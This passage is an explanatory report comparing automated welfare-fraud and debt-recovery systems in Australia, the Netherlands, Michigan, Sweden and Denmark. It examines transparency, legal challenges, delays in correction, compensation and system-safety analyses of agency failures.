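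Australia had a similar problem with debt recovery. Ms B had asked for a reassessment, and the department had given her more time to find documents, but a debt collector still contacted her for payment. The department mistakenly told Ms H in a letter that she did not need to do anything more. Eight days later, a collector demanded the full A$5,874.53. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Services Australia not try to recover a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows it, and that it give people a proper chance to challenge a debt before referring it for collection.

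### Where a duty to report ends

All these benefit systems depend on information that only the recipient may have at first. Glenn considered it entirely reasonable for the Australian department to ask people about a mismatch. About one in five of the people it contacted had no debt once they explained, roughly the same share as under the old manual reviews. He thought the request became unfair when people had to collect evidence from many years earlier or could not get it. The tax office asked people with simple tax affairs to keep their records for two years. Glenn thought a similar period might be reasonable for benefit recipients, but not six or seven years, especially without warning.

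The Australian government had made this worse in 2016, when Parliament removed the six-year limit on recovering social security debts and so allowed older claims. The Royal Commission recommended restoring the limit because it saw no reason to treat benefit recipients differently from other debtors.

An agency's response when people do not answer is a better test of whether it makes them prove their innocence than whether it asks them at all. When recipients did not answer, the Australian department contacted their employers under the manual reviews but raised a debt under Robodebt. A duty to report can justify a question, and perhaps a modest penalty for ignoring a proper legal notice, but it is not evidence that somebody earned A$1,000 in a fortnight when they had no work.

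By this test, Australia and Michigan clearly reversed the burden of proof. The Netherlands clearly did so in the team's treatment of whole groups of parents, but its all-or-nothing rule is better described as a disproportionate penalty with a similar effect. These three cases also had the most false accusations, but that is weak evidence that the reversal was a separate cause, because an agency that demands money without proof will almost inevitably demand some that nobody owes. The reversal is better seen as the way savings targets and suspicion led to false debts.

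In Rotterdam, there was at most a mild form of payment suspension, when the city stopped the benefits of the woman who brought the wrong bank statements. Providing statements is an ordinary duty. The city responded harshly to a mistake, but the evidence does not show that it treated missing papers as proof of a debt.

There is no good evidence that the burden of proof was reversed in Denmark, since a data match does not create a debt. Udbetaling Danmark's wide access to data, which critics describe as surveillance, also reduces what claimants have to prove. But registers can't show everything. A pensioner who shares a flat with a friend may have to convince a caseworker that they are not a couple, and neither will have a document that proves it.

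## Why could affected people not see how they had been judged?

People can answer an accusation only if they know what it is based on. Someone judged by an agency's software may not know that the agency used it, what data it held, what rule it applied, or how to contest the result. An agency can disclose some of this information and withhold the rest, and a person who lacks only one piece may still be unable to correct a mistake.

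### Four things people did not know

Swedish parents under investigation did not know that an algorithm had flagged them, according to Lighthouse Reports. In Denmark, Amnesty International obtained the template of a letter that Copenhagen sends to people whom the Joint Data Unit has flagged. The municipality tells them that it has opened a case about where they live after a "register coordination", which means combining their information from public registers "based on certain criteria". The letter does not name the criteria or mention an algorithm. A municipal official said that recipients often phoned to ask what "register coordination" meant.

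The Copenhagen letter invites people to send a lease or proof of rent, and they can appeal the decision. A woman who lives where she says she does can therefore clear herself without knowing about the algorithm. But unless she knows that a model selected her, she can't object that it did so unfairly, for example because of her foreign ties. Danish law requires authorities to tell people about unfavourable facts before deciding a case, but not to tell them that an algorithm led to the case.

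Dutch parents who asked the tax authority for their files received incomplete ones, some with whole pages blacked out, so they could not check whether officials had lost a contract or misread a payment. Oldenhof, Kersing and van Zoonen (2024), drawing on existing reports and press coverage in *Sphere transgressions in the Dutch digital welfare state*, add that the authority stopped the allowances of groups of parents without explanation, and that some parents did not know it had labelled them fraudsters. They also found that the authority's own staff could not see how the risk model worked, so officials could not have explained its selections to parents who asked. But the authority could have kept parents uninformed without a complicated model, since officials can withhold reasons and black out pages in any file.

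In Australia, people could not see the rule used to judge them. The security guard was able to reply and confirmed his annual income online, but the department had not made clear to him that it would average the figure.

Michigan's unemployment agency sent questionnaires and notices to online accounts that many claimants no longer used because they had stopped claiming benefits. Someone who learned of a fraud finding only when the state took their tax refund had probably missed the 30-day deadline to appeal, even if the notice was clear.

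### Requests for information in Sweden and Denmark

Lighthouse Reports sent its first request for information to Sweden's Social Insurance Agency in October 2021. Over three years its reporters sent dozens more and went to court twice, but the agency refused nearly all the requests. It would not even disclose how many people its algorithms had flagged, arguing that this would help fraudsters avoid detection. As a test, the reporters asked for information that the agency had already published in its annual reports. The agency refused that too, calling it confidential.

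The risk of gaming cannot justify the last refusal, because the information was already available to fraudsters in annual reports. This account comes from the people whose requests were refused, but the agency has not claimed to be more open than they describe. When asked whether the agency should be more transparent, Anders Viseth, who oversees the algorithm, replied, "I don't think we need to be." The agency's data protection officer had questioned the system's legality in a 2020 note.

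In March 2022 a journalist asked Udbetaling Danmark, the Danish benefits authority, for documentation of the machine-learning models it used to check maternity benefits, child allowances and pensions. The authority released three documents with some information removed, saying that the full version would be a manual for evading the checks. The journalist replied that nobody could use it that way without understanding advanced mathematics, and that some of the data were difficult or impossible to change. The authority agreed that the average citizen would not follow the mathematics, but pointed out that organised criminals had tried to defraud Danish benefits before.

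In *Udbetaling Danmark kunne undtage oplysninger fra aktindsigt for at beskytte væsentlige hensyn* (Folketingets Ombudsmand, 2022), the Danish parliamentary ombudsman accepted the redactions, but the decision gives the authority only limited support. The ombudsman wrote that the office lacked the expertise to judge whether the information would really help people evade checks. It could therefore criticise the authority's assessment only in special circumstances, and it found none. The legal exemption also did not require weighing the need for checks against the public's interest in understanding them.

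A second dispute went worse for the authority. In April 2024, a journalist asked for its data protection impact assessment of six checks that used artificial intelligence. Such an assessment sets out the risks that using data poses to people's rights. Udbetaling Danmark withheld some details because they were wrong and therefore, it argued, irrelevant. It also added the Danish word for "can" to several headings, which it said were incorrect without it, and told the journalist about the change.

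In *Myndigheder kan ikke generelt undlade at ekstrahere forkerte oplysninger* (2025), Folketingets Ombudsmand found significant errors in how an authority had handled incorrect facts in a risk assessment. These facts were in the final version, so the authority had relied partly on them to judge the risks. The public could not check the basis for that judgment if an authority could withhold anything that turned out to be false. The authority had released the facts by 27 March 2025.

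The ombudsman again accepted that Udbetaling Danmark could withhold details of what its checks look for, such as which facts about other people it examines to decide whether a claimant is single. But during the case, the authority released several passages it had originally withheld to protect its checks, including large parts of an annex on its tools. It had evidently redacted more than necessary, and it discovered this only because somebody complained.

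### Does disclosure help fraudsters?

The agencies' argument that disclosure would help fraudsters avoid detection is plausible for some information. If an agency looks for people who register several vehicles in a short time, a fraudster who knows this can register some in a friend's name. Knowing the exact thresholds would help the fraudster even more.

The argument for secrecy is much weaker for a rule that calculates a debt. If the Australian department had told people that it would divide their annual pay by 26, honest recipients could have objected, and nobody would have found it easier to hide wages from the tax office. Telling someone already under investigation that a computer selected them also reveals little, because the investigation has already alerted them.

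Whether disclosing a risk model would help people avoid checks depends largely on whether they can change the data it uses. Age was the most important variable in Rotterdam's model, and fraudsters cannot change their age, but claimants can change a registered address or hide a relationship. An agency could publish the variables people cannot alter and keep the thresholds for the others secret, although an applicant might still learn something from the partial list.

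Rotterdam gave journalists its model, and they found that it gave higher risk scores to women and people with poor Dutch. The city had stopped using the model in 2021, two years before they published, so fraudsters could not have used the results to avoid its checks. The case is good evidence that a city can open a retired model to outside testing, but it does not show whether disclosing a model still in use would increase fraud. Lighthouse Reports also obtained technical documentation in France and Spain of the kind that Sweden refused to release. Other welfare authorities have evidently found such disclosure acceptable, but showing that it did no harm would require figures on fraud before and after.

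Agencies can also make inside knowledge less useful by choosing some people at random, as Rotterdam did, because nobody can prepare for a random draw. They can show a secret model to an independent expert without publishing it. The Danish ombudsman saw the withheld documents but could not assess them, so a reviewer needs technical knowledge as well as access.

### The Dutch judgment on SyRI

The Netherlands had a separate system, Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI), which let public bodies link their files to look for benefit, tax and labour law abuses. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data. According to the government, the risk model gave points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer ones, and anyone whose total exceeded a preset threshold was a potential hit. For example, if the threshold were 10 points, and a second address scored 4 and unexplained savings 7, a person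 with both would be a potential hit but a person with only one would not.

Staff at the labour inspectorate then reviewed the potential hits and could file a risk report. They could keep the report for two years, and the police could learn of it on request. The law did not require anyone to tell the person it concerned.

When several civil society organisations sued, the government refused to disclose the model or its warning signs, even to the judges, arguing that people might adjust their behaviour. It described the system as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts. The Hague District Court (2020) found that it could not check this description because the government had provided no objectively verifiable information.

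The court agreed that fraud was a serious problem, that authorities should use new technology against it, and that there was a pressing need for such measures. But it held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Outsiders could not see how the model worked, so people could hardly defend themselves against a risk report. The court also could not tell whether the system discriminated, which was a concern because the authorities had used it only in neighbourhoods they considered problem areas. The inspectorate's human review did not solve the problem, since its method of making the final selection was also secret.

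Human Rights Watch (2020) wrote that the court was not persuaded that the authorities had to hide the risk model. This goes slightly further than the court's reasoning, which did not require publication in every case. The court objected to keeping the model secret without legal safeguards to compensate. The SyRI legislation might have fared better if it had provided for a thorough independent review before each project. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants.

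Secrecy also made it harder for individuals to sue. The government announced each SyRI project in its official gazette and let people ask to see the register of risk reports, but it did not have to tell individuals that it had processed their data. The court dismissed the claims of two writers because they had not shown a concrete link between their lives and SyRI's data processing. The organisations could continue their case because they represented a wider interest.

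The Danish and Dutch decisions differed despite similar arguments because they addressed different legal questions. The Danish ombudsman considered whether an exemption from disclosure covered the documents, while the Dutch court considered whether the whole system, including its secrecy, struck a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life. The Danish decisions therefore do not show that Udbetaling Danmark's models would pass the Dutch court's test.

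### The right to an explanation in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where such decisions are allowed, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Agencies that use risk scores usually reply that a human makes the decision.

The EU Court of Justice weakened this defence in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions*, the score itself counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

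In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union set out what people can ask for. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The credit company told her only that it had weighted certain data about her equally, and the information she received suggested that her credit was good. The court held that she was entitled to a clear and concise explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement, but it might be enough to tell her how different personal data would have changed the result.

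An explanation of an averaged debt could be short: "We spread your annual pay over 26 fortnights. If we had used the earnings you reported, you would owe nothing." The recipient would see the mistake at once. If an organisation claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court can examine the material and decide how much to disclose.

It is less clear how far this helps people selected for investigation because of a risk score. Sweden's agency automatically sent the highest scorers to its control department. That seems to count as drawing strongly on a score, although the SCHUFA case concerned contracts. The effect on the person must also be serious enough to meet the GDPR's definition of an automated decision. The Hague District Court thought that a SyRI risk report significantly affected a person's private life, but it did not decide whether the report met that definition. National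 parliaments can also restrict the right to an explanation, within limits.

### Errors that nobody reports

When people cannot see how they were judged, the control structure loses feedback. Suppose an agency issues 10,000 debts, of which 1,000 are false. If 200 of the people with false debts can work out what went wrong and 50 of them appeal, the agency sees challenges to 0.5 per cent of its debts when 10 per cent are wrong. Its managers may conclude in good faith that the system works.

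Regulators can have the same problem. The Danish Data Protection Authority told Amnesty International that it could intervene only after receiving inquiries or complaints, but people who do not know that an algorithm selected them are unlikely to complain about it. The authority has taken some initiative, however. The 2024 request in Denmark arose from a survey of artificial intelligence in the public sector, for which the authority had collected information from agencies in 2023.

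Udbetaling Danmark could look for errors without waiting for complaints. Officials told Amnesty International that they aim for a similar true positive rate across demographic groups, so the models should find a similar share of actual fraud and error cases in each. A model can pass this test and still flag innocent people in one group far more often than in another. The authority also said it had not kept records of its evaluations. It may test the models during development and discard the results, but in that case neither outsiders nor later staff can check them.

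### What transparency does not achieve

Robodebt's method was public for most of the time it ran. The acting Commonwealth Ombudsman described its income averaging in a public report in 2017, and critics attacked it for years, but the department did not stop until November 2019. Knowing how a debt had been calculated did not help people who lacked the payslips to disprove it.

Agencies can also fail to use what their own staff know. Oldenhof and colleagues describe a Dutch tax official who wrote a critical report about stopping parents' benefits without proper explanation or regard for proportionality. Coworkers told the official not to get involved in policy.

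Publicity made Robodebt easier to challenge. By the time Deanna Amato sued, her lawyers knew how the department had calculated her debt and could base their case on its use of income averaging.

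## Why did correction from outside take years?

Courts, ombudsmen, auditors and parliaments should stop an agency that gets the law or the facts wrong. They are feedback channels in a control structure, and they help only if their findings reach somebody who can change the practice and cannot ignore them.

### Warnings and corrections, case by case

In the table, a warning is any documented sign of the problem from inside or outside the agency. A formal finding is an official body's conclusion that the practice itself, and not just one decision, was unlawful or seriously flawed. Redress means money the state returned or paid to the people affected.

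| Case | First warning | First formal finding | Practice stopped | Redress began | Warning to finding | Finding to stop | Stop to redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Nov 2014, legal advice | Mar 2017, tribunal | Nov 2019 | May 2020, refunds announced | 2 years 4 months | 2 years 8 months | 6 months |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2013, ombudsman | Aug 2017, ombudsman | Oct 2019 | After the 2019 rulings, unfinished in 2026 | About 4 years | 2 years 2 months | No single date |
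| MiDAS | Jul 2014, judge in a single case | Sep 2015, US Department of Labor | Aug 2015 | 2016, refunds | 14 months | Stopped a month before | Within 16 months |
| Swedish risk profile | 2018, inspectorate | 2018, inspectorate | Summer 2025 | None reported | None | About 7 years | – |
| Rotterdam | Feb 2021, internal auditors | Apr 2021, Court of Auditors | 2021 | None reported | 2 months | Under 9 months | – |
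| Denmark | 2019, Justitia | None against the models | In use in 2024 | None reported | – | – | – |

The dates of the first warnings are the least reliable, because there is often an earlier warning. Before the Dutch act of 2005 passed, the Council of State advised that it needed a hardship clause to prevent "grave injustices". Counting from that advice would make the Dutch delay about 14 years. Sources also differ by a month on the date of the Australian legal advice. LSJ dates it to November 2014, and *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) dates it to December.

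The delay is better measured from a formal finding to the end of the practice. It was more than two years in Australia and the Netherlands and about seven in Sweden. Correction was not slow in every case, since Rotterdam stopped within the year and Michigan's agency switched off its automatic findings a month before the federal department objected to them.

Even a fairly quick correction can come too late when software makes the decisions. MiDAS produced 40,195 computer-only findings in 22 months, or about 1,800 a month. At the 85 per cent reversal rate, about 1,550 a month were wrong. At that pace, the system would have made about 20,000 false findings in the 13 months between Judge Bondar's ruling and the switch-off.

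### Warnings that went no further

The Department of Social Services received the 2014 legal advice against averaging. According to LSJ, there is no evidence that the department passed the advice on at the time to the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments.

SBS reported that Human Services asked for legal advice three times in 2015 but never asked directly whether averaging was lawful. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, said one department had asked about data matching and received no legal advice, while the other had the advice and did not share it.

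Poor communication explains only part of the delay. Information Age reported that Mark Withnell, the Human Services official whom the anti-corruption commission found corrupt, knew of the 2014 advice when he misled Social Services officers in 2015. So at least one senior person in the department that ran the scheme knew about the legal doubt.

The tribunal's decisions met a similar obstacle. The law required the department's Secretary, its most senior official, to take relevant tribunal decisions into account, but Kyrou notes the Royal Commission's finding that nobody had told the Secretary about the adverse ones. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling against the scheme. In 2018 the Secretary of Human Services raised concerns about the scheme's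 legality with the department's chief lawyer, but the scheme ran for more than another year.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2017 investigation could have exposed the legal problem, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, another official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during it. Glenn's report accepted that the debts were accurate on the information the department had. The deception weakens that defence of Robodebt, because his office relied on officials for its understanding of the scheme.

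In the Netherlands, the best internal warning came from Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority. In March 2017 she wrote a memo that called the authority's treatment of parents it had wrongly accused of fraud "reprehensible" and recommended compensation. The authority ignored her. The memo became public in October 2020, shortly before the parliamentary hearings and a year after the highest administrative court had changed its position.

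Members of parliament could not easily have found such a document themselves. Bouwmeester reports that the cabinet routinely refused their requests for information on the grounds that the papers contained officials' personal opinions on policy. For a long time, the cabinet also gave parliament incomplete information about the use of second nationality as a sign of risk.

### Cases that ended without a binding ruling

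Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal heard benefit cases at two levels. At the first, hearings were private, the department did not normally attend, and the tribunal did not publish its decisions. At the second, both sides had to take part and the tribunal usually published its decisions. If the department lost at the first level, it could keep the decision unpublished by not appealing.

Kyrou, a Federal Court judge who headed the tribunal when he gave his speech, cites 431 first-level decisions between 2016 and 2022 in which members questioned the legal basis for averaging. Members accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case in about 114 others, about a fifth of the total. The department appealed none of the 431.

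Other counts are lower. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* gives 424, and Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gives 220 in the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023). Kyrou's total covers decisions up to 2022, so some probably came after the department had stopped averaging.

Carney himself made the best-known decision, on 8 March 2017. He put legal questions to the department and invited it to the hearing. It did not attend, and its written submissions left two of the questions unanswered and did not consider whether averaging was lawful. He ruled that averaging tax data could not prove an overpayment. The department decided it had no grounds to challenge the ruling. The government's duty to behave fairly in litigation required the department to tell the tribunal about the decision in later cases, but it did not.

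The department's excuse for carrying on was that tribunal members did not all agree. One member's decision does not bind another, but an agency that thinks most members are wrong can appeal for a ruling. The department's own lawyers had found no legal error in the decisions it lost. In May 2018, one recommendation was against appealing because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". This is the best evidence that the department avoided a ruling on purpose. *'Compromised' in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) describes how lawyers at Social Services sought advice to justify averaging in September 2017, when its lawfulness was already in question.

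A ruling by the Federal Court would have been much harder to ignore, but a court needs a live dispute to decide. Madeleine Masterton challenged a debt of about A$40,000 there in February 2019. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reported that the department dropped her debt after a government solicitor advised it in March that the scheme was probably unlawful. It did so in May, shortly before the hearing, which left the judge with nothing to decide. Cancelling the debt was cheap compared with the A$1.7 billion that the government had expected in its 2015 budget from the package that included Robodebt.

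The same thing nearly happened to Deanna Amato's case. According to Carney, it reached a hearing only because the government would not pay interest on the tax refund it had taken from her. He says the government "gamed" the courts and the tribunal. Carney is not a neutral observer, since officials had disregarded his own decisions, but the Royal Commission's account of the tribunal cases supports him. The Canberra Times quotes the Commission's finding that, by not appealing, Social Services was "shielded from the adverse publicity" that would have followed.

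Settling a case does not always hide the problem. Michigan's agency also ended a lawsuit by agreement in 2017, but the agreement barred it from ever returning to computer-only fraud findings. That protected people who had not sued, whereas cancelling Masterton's debt helped only Masterton.

Australia has since changed the law to make such defeats harder to hide. The new tribunal must publish decisions with significant legal conclusions, and its president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems. The tribunal can also compel an agency to attend, and a senior panel can give guidance that other members must consider. Kyrou thinks the new rules would have led the tribunal to deal with Robodebt by March 2017, but he concedes that the department could still have avoided a panel decision by offering to settle.

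Carney goes further and says the reforms will guarantee that Robodebt cannot happen again. But he also calculates that the tribunal dealt with only 5 in every 10,000 of the false debts, and publishing decisions does nothing for people who never appeal. A scheme that few people appeal against could still run for a long time before the tribunal noticed a pattern.

### When parliament and the courts agreed with the agency

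The Dutch tax authority had less need to hide its defeats, because the highest administrative court kept ruling in its favour. Bouwmeester studied how weak control by parliament and the courts helped the scandal begin and last, using legislation, parliamentary debates, inquiry reports and earlier research. He examined how parliament made the law, how it monitored the government afterwards and how the courts reviewed individual decisions. At each stage he asked whether the institution had protected people from abuse of power, and whether it had given the government information that could improve its policy.

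Parliament passed the 2005 act without a hardship clause, against the Council of State's advice, and paid little attention to what reclaiming whole allowances would do to families. In its explanatory notes, the government expected recipients to bear the risk of wrong estimates.

After the Bulgarian fraud affair in 2013, the government proposed tougher penalties. The Council of State warned that the bill would weaken legal certainty and access to justice, and that passing it so quickly might prevent careful scrutiny. The junior finance minister warned that innocent people might suffer. Most members of parliament asked for even stricter rules, and both chambers approved the bill unanimously within six months of the debate on the affair.

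The national ombudsman reported in 2013 on the harm of reclaiming benefits from vulnerable people, in 2015 on the need to consider individual circumstances, and in 2017 on the severe hardship of parents in the childcare benefits case. For a long time, only a few members of parliament did much about these problems.

Parents who challenged the authority directly could wait years for a reply to their objection. Those who reached a court faced the all-or-nothing reading of the law. Some lower courts, including Rotterdam's in 2013, tried a more proportionate approach, but the Council of State consistently overruled them. It changed its interpretation only on 23 October 2019, in two judgments, and in 2021 it admitted that it had not given parents the protection they could expect.

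The authority received feedback from the courts, but the feedback was wrong. Each ruling in its favour confirmed its process model, in which the law required full repayment. An official who read those rulings had good reason to think the authority was acting lawfully. As the government's adviser, the Council of State had warned of grave injustices without a hardship clause, yet as the highest administrative court it then enforced the strict reading for years.

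Bouwmeester has strong evidence of what these institutions did, but weaker evidence of what would have happened if they had acted differently. He studied only one country in detail, said little about decisions inside the tax authority, and himself warns about hindsight. The courts' deference explains why full repayment lasted so long, but not why the anti-fraud team assumed that most of the people it dealt with were guilty, or why officials withheld files that parents needed for their defence. Australia also differs, because the scheme there survived even though most of the tribunal members who considered averaging rejected it.

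### Supervisors who could not force a change

Sweden's Inspectorate for Social Security had the data and concluded in 2018 that the risk profile treated parents unequally. The Social Insurance Agency rejected the analysis and kept the profile, so lack of access to data does not explain the delay there. The press investigation of November 2024 brought results much sooner, leading the Swedish data protection authority (IMY) to open an inspection in June 2025.

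IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) describes its inquiry into how the agency processed personal data when choosing which parents to check among those claiming benefit for a sick child, and whether this complied with data protection law. On 5 September the agency replied that it had used a machine-learning risk profile, had stopped using it just over a month earlier, and had no current plans to bring it back. On 18 November 2025 IMY closed the case because the processing it had meant to examine had ended, without ruling on whether the profile had been legal.

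The agency told Computer Weekly (*Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*) that it had stopped using the profile so that it could assess whether the profile complied with the EU's new AI regulation. It also said that it now receives absence data from employers, which it expects to be fairly accurate. That would be an improvement, because an employer's record that a mother missed work is evidence about her claim, whereas a risk score is a prediction based on other people. A year earlier the agency had insisted that its system complied fully with Swedish law. The timing suggests that the inspection played a part, but does not prove it.

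As in the Masterton case, the dispute ended before anyone could rule on it. The important difference is that the Swedish agency stopped the practice for every parent. There is no decision that other agencies would have to follow, or that parents flagged in earlier years could use. IMY's inspection also covered only one benefit, so its findings don't cover risk profiles the agency might use elsewhere.

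According to Dedyaev, New York's auditors could not get data they needed or enforce their findings. The state's labour department had publicly claimed to have prevented more than US$36 billion in unemployment fraud. When the State Comptroller audited the department, the department could not document the figure and refused to hand over the data. A bill on the subject passed the state Assembly but never got a vote in the Senate.

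Australia's Administrative Review Council was responsible for monitoring the federal system of administrative law. The government stopped funding it in the 2015–16 budget, which also introduced Robodebt, though this may have been a coincidence. Kyrou thinks the council would probably have called publicly for an end to the scheme once the tribunal started rejecting it. The government could have ignored that too, but the attorney-general would have had to table the council's report in parliament, where it would have been harder to ignore than an unpublished decision. The council is now part of the reformed system.

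Correction was faster in Michigan and Rotterdam, which had advantages missing elsewhere. Michigan's employees told the director that the system was finding fraud too often, and she had the power to switch it off. Rotterdam's auditors could examine the algorithm, and the city accepted their recommendations. Rotterdam could also stop more easily because its model performed little better than chance, whereas ending Robodebt meant giving up savings the government had already budgeted.

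### Redress after the systems stopped

Dedyaev contrasts the single administrative decision that started MiDAS with its reversal, which took nine years and cost US$20 million. The nine years combine two delays. The agency ended computer-only findings after less than two years and was paying refunds by 2016. Compensation for the harm took until January 2024, more than eight years after the findings stopped.

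Much of that wait was spent settling whether people could sue for damages at all. In *Bauserman*, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled only in 2022 that claimants could seek damages for violations of their rights under the state constitution. The settlement averages at most about US$6,700 for each of the roughly 3,000 people who share it, before legal costs, and many people the system had wrongly accused had no share in it.

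Australia's refunds began sooner, but compensation has come in stages. Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes the first payment, approved on 11 June 2021, as interest for some class action members, with legal costs included. It therefore compensated people mainly for being without their money, not for distress or hardship. The law firm Gordon Legal appealed against that settlement in September 2024, after the Royal Commission revealed that officials had tried to mislead investigators.

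The Commonwealth agreed to pay a further A$475 million. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland called the payment compensation for the harm the scheme had caused. The court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. Legal costs of up to A$13.5 million and administration costs of up to A$60 million are additional.

About 125,000 people have registered for a share, according to AAP, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each. Registration closed in March 2026, with late entries until May. The government had sent the notices by post, email, text message or online government inbox. Some people who missed Robodebt's original letters because they had moved may have missed these notices too, although there are no figures for that.

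Claimants can choose a fixed payment, which Services Australia expects to make between October 2026 and March 2027, or an individual assessment, with payments starting in mid-2028. Someone who received a false debt in 2016 could therefore wait about 12 years for full compensation. The government plans to exempt the payments from tax and benefit income tests, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, but the tax change may not pass until mid-2027.

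Holding officials to account has also been slow. The Royal Commission referred six people to the anti-corruption commission in July 2023. The anti-corruption commission at first declined to pursue them because the Royal Commission had already fully explored their conduct and it could not impose sanctions itself (Curtis, *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*). It later reversed that decision and in April 2025 began an investigation involving more than 40 witnesses.

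In March 2026 the commission reported that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and it cleared the other four. The Ombudsman could have used the finding about Wilson nine years earlier. The commission did not refer the two to prosecutors, because key admissions they or others had made to it were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was insufficient. It made no recommendations because the government had already carried out the Royal Commission's proposals on the budget process and on how agencies answer the Ombudsman.

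Compensation is furthest from complete in the Netherlands. Palmen, whose memo the tax authority had ignored, became the junior minister responsible for it in December 2024. She thought the state had set up the compensation operation too quickly, before anyone knew the full extent of the scandal and without hearing from the parents.

The cabinet aimed to finish compensating parents by 2027. An emergency committee concluded in January 2025 that the existing approach would need another 15 to 20 years, so the last parents might not get their money until the 2040s. The committee considered government agencies unsuitable for setting the amounts because they were not generous enough, and recommended giving most of the work to a private foundation.

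## What does a system safety analysis explain that other accounts do not?

In Australia and the Netherlands, officials received warnings about unlawful or unfair practices but ignored them or did not pass them on. Communication can also fail in an agency's routine work, for example when one office misreads another's records. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have used STPA, Leveson's method of finding hazards by examining orders and feedback, to look for such faults in Dutch agencies.

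### Three faults in the Dutch tax administration

In *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe (2025) applied system safety analysis to the childcare benefits scandal and found three faults that safety engineers already knew from other complex systems.

The tax authority had a shared register of fraud signals, called FSV after its Dutch name. A signal was a recorded reason for suspicion, such as a tip or the output of a risk model. Several divisions could add and change signals, and each followed its own procedures, so caseworkers could not tell who had entered a signal, who had changed it or whether anyone had acted on it. For example, a business inspector might add a childminding agency to the register because he wanted to look at its accounts. A benefits caseworker who did not know this might take the entry as a reason to distrust every parent who used the agency.

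Enbergs's earlier master's thesis, *Controlling the Point of Emergence* (2024), describes the register in more detail. The division for small and medium-sized businesses owned it, but the benefits division and the fraud investigators also used it. Staff sent some signals to other public bodies before anyone had verified them, so a mistake could spread beyond the tax authority. The authority also had no procedure for recovering when the system failed.

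The monitoring list contained people whom officials suspected of fraud or gross negligence. They stayed on it for 4.8 years on average. During that time, risk models flagged any new signal about them and sent it to a caseworker for a personal check. Until 2019 the authority also used data from the list to train and test these models. More checks gave caseworkers more chances to find a mistake or wrongly find fraud, and the results then influenced whom the models flagged.

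An invented example shows how strong such a loop can be. Suppose 1,000 parents are on a list, 1,000 similar parents are not, and every parent has a 10 per cent chance each year of making a mistake on a form. Officials check all the listed parents every year, but only 5 per cent of the others. After five years, they would have found at least one mistake by about 410 listed parents and about 25 of the others. A model trained on these records would rate the listed parents as about 16 times as risky, although both groups made mistakes equally often.

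According to *Sphere transgressions in the Dutch digital welfare state*, the finance ministry said officials treated someone as a suspect only for a specific period, which a civil servant had to set, extend and end by hand. If this applied to the monitoring list, the 4.8 years suggest that many people stayed on it because nobody removed them, although officials may have set long periods deliberately.

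The remaining fault concerned a checkbox labelled "1x1". A tick meant that a caseworker had to assess the person's case individually, but staff at the national debt collection centre thought it meant that the authority had proved fraud, and they refused these people a personal payment plan. Enbergs explains that the centre had no direct access to the register and worked from lists that included the "1x1" mark. The centre could therefore refuse a parent a plan even if no official had decided that she had acted with intent or gross negligence.

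This could happen without a software malfunction. The caseworker ticked the box correctly, the system passed the tick on correctly, and the collectors applied the rule for fraudsters to someone who had not committed fraud. An audit of the risk model would have missed the mistake, because it happened after the model had run.

The main source for the list and the checkbox is a 2021 investigation of the register by the accounting firm PwC, so the study reinterprets evidence that was already public. The researchers searched the documents with a tool based on GPT-4 and say they reviewed the results. They do not report how many parents were on the list, how many lost a payment plan because of the checkbox, or how often the loop led to a false accusation. The study is good evidence that these faults existed, but it does not show how much of the harm they caused.

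### Conflicting duties in Dutch social security

In *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare*, Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe (2025) studied UWV, which handles unemployment insurance, and the Social Insurance Bank (SVB), two agencies that use algorithms to pay benefits and enforce the rules. They drew on documents and expert interviews to establish which organisations were involved, what each wanted and what powers it had, then used this information for an STPA study.

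They identified three hazards, each of which can lead to several losses. The examples in the right-hand column come from the cases compared here, not from their study.

| Hazard | Possible losses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm uses flawed logic | Wrong benefit amounts, unjust investigations, inefficient help | Averaging income in Australia and Michigan |
| An algorithm uses flawed information | Wrong benefit amounts, unjust investigations, people receiving benefits they should not | The data import fault in MiDAS |
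| People misunderstand the role of algorithms | Unclaimed benefits, wrongly claimed benefits, inability to exercise rights | Swedish parents who did not know an algorithm had flagged them |

The list of losses includes benefits that people wrongly receive and benefits they fail to claim. An agency with only a fraud mandate would probably overlook the unclaimed benefits.

Segeren and colleagues also found that the agencies had conflicting duties, which they call "double binds":

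- They have to use algorithms to work efficiently, and they also have to keep those algorithms from harming people.
- They have to pay attention to personal circumstances while standardising and automating their work.
- They have to serve recipients and also investigate them for fraud.
- They have to find solutions that suit each person and still treat everyone equally.

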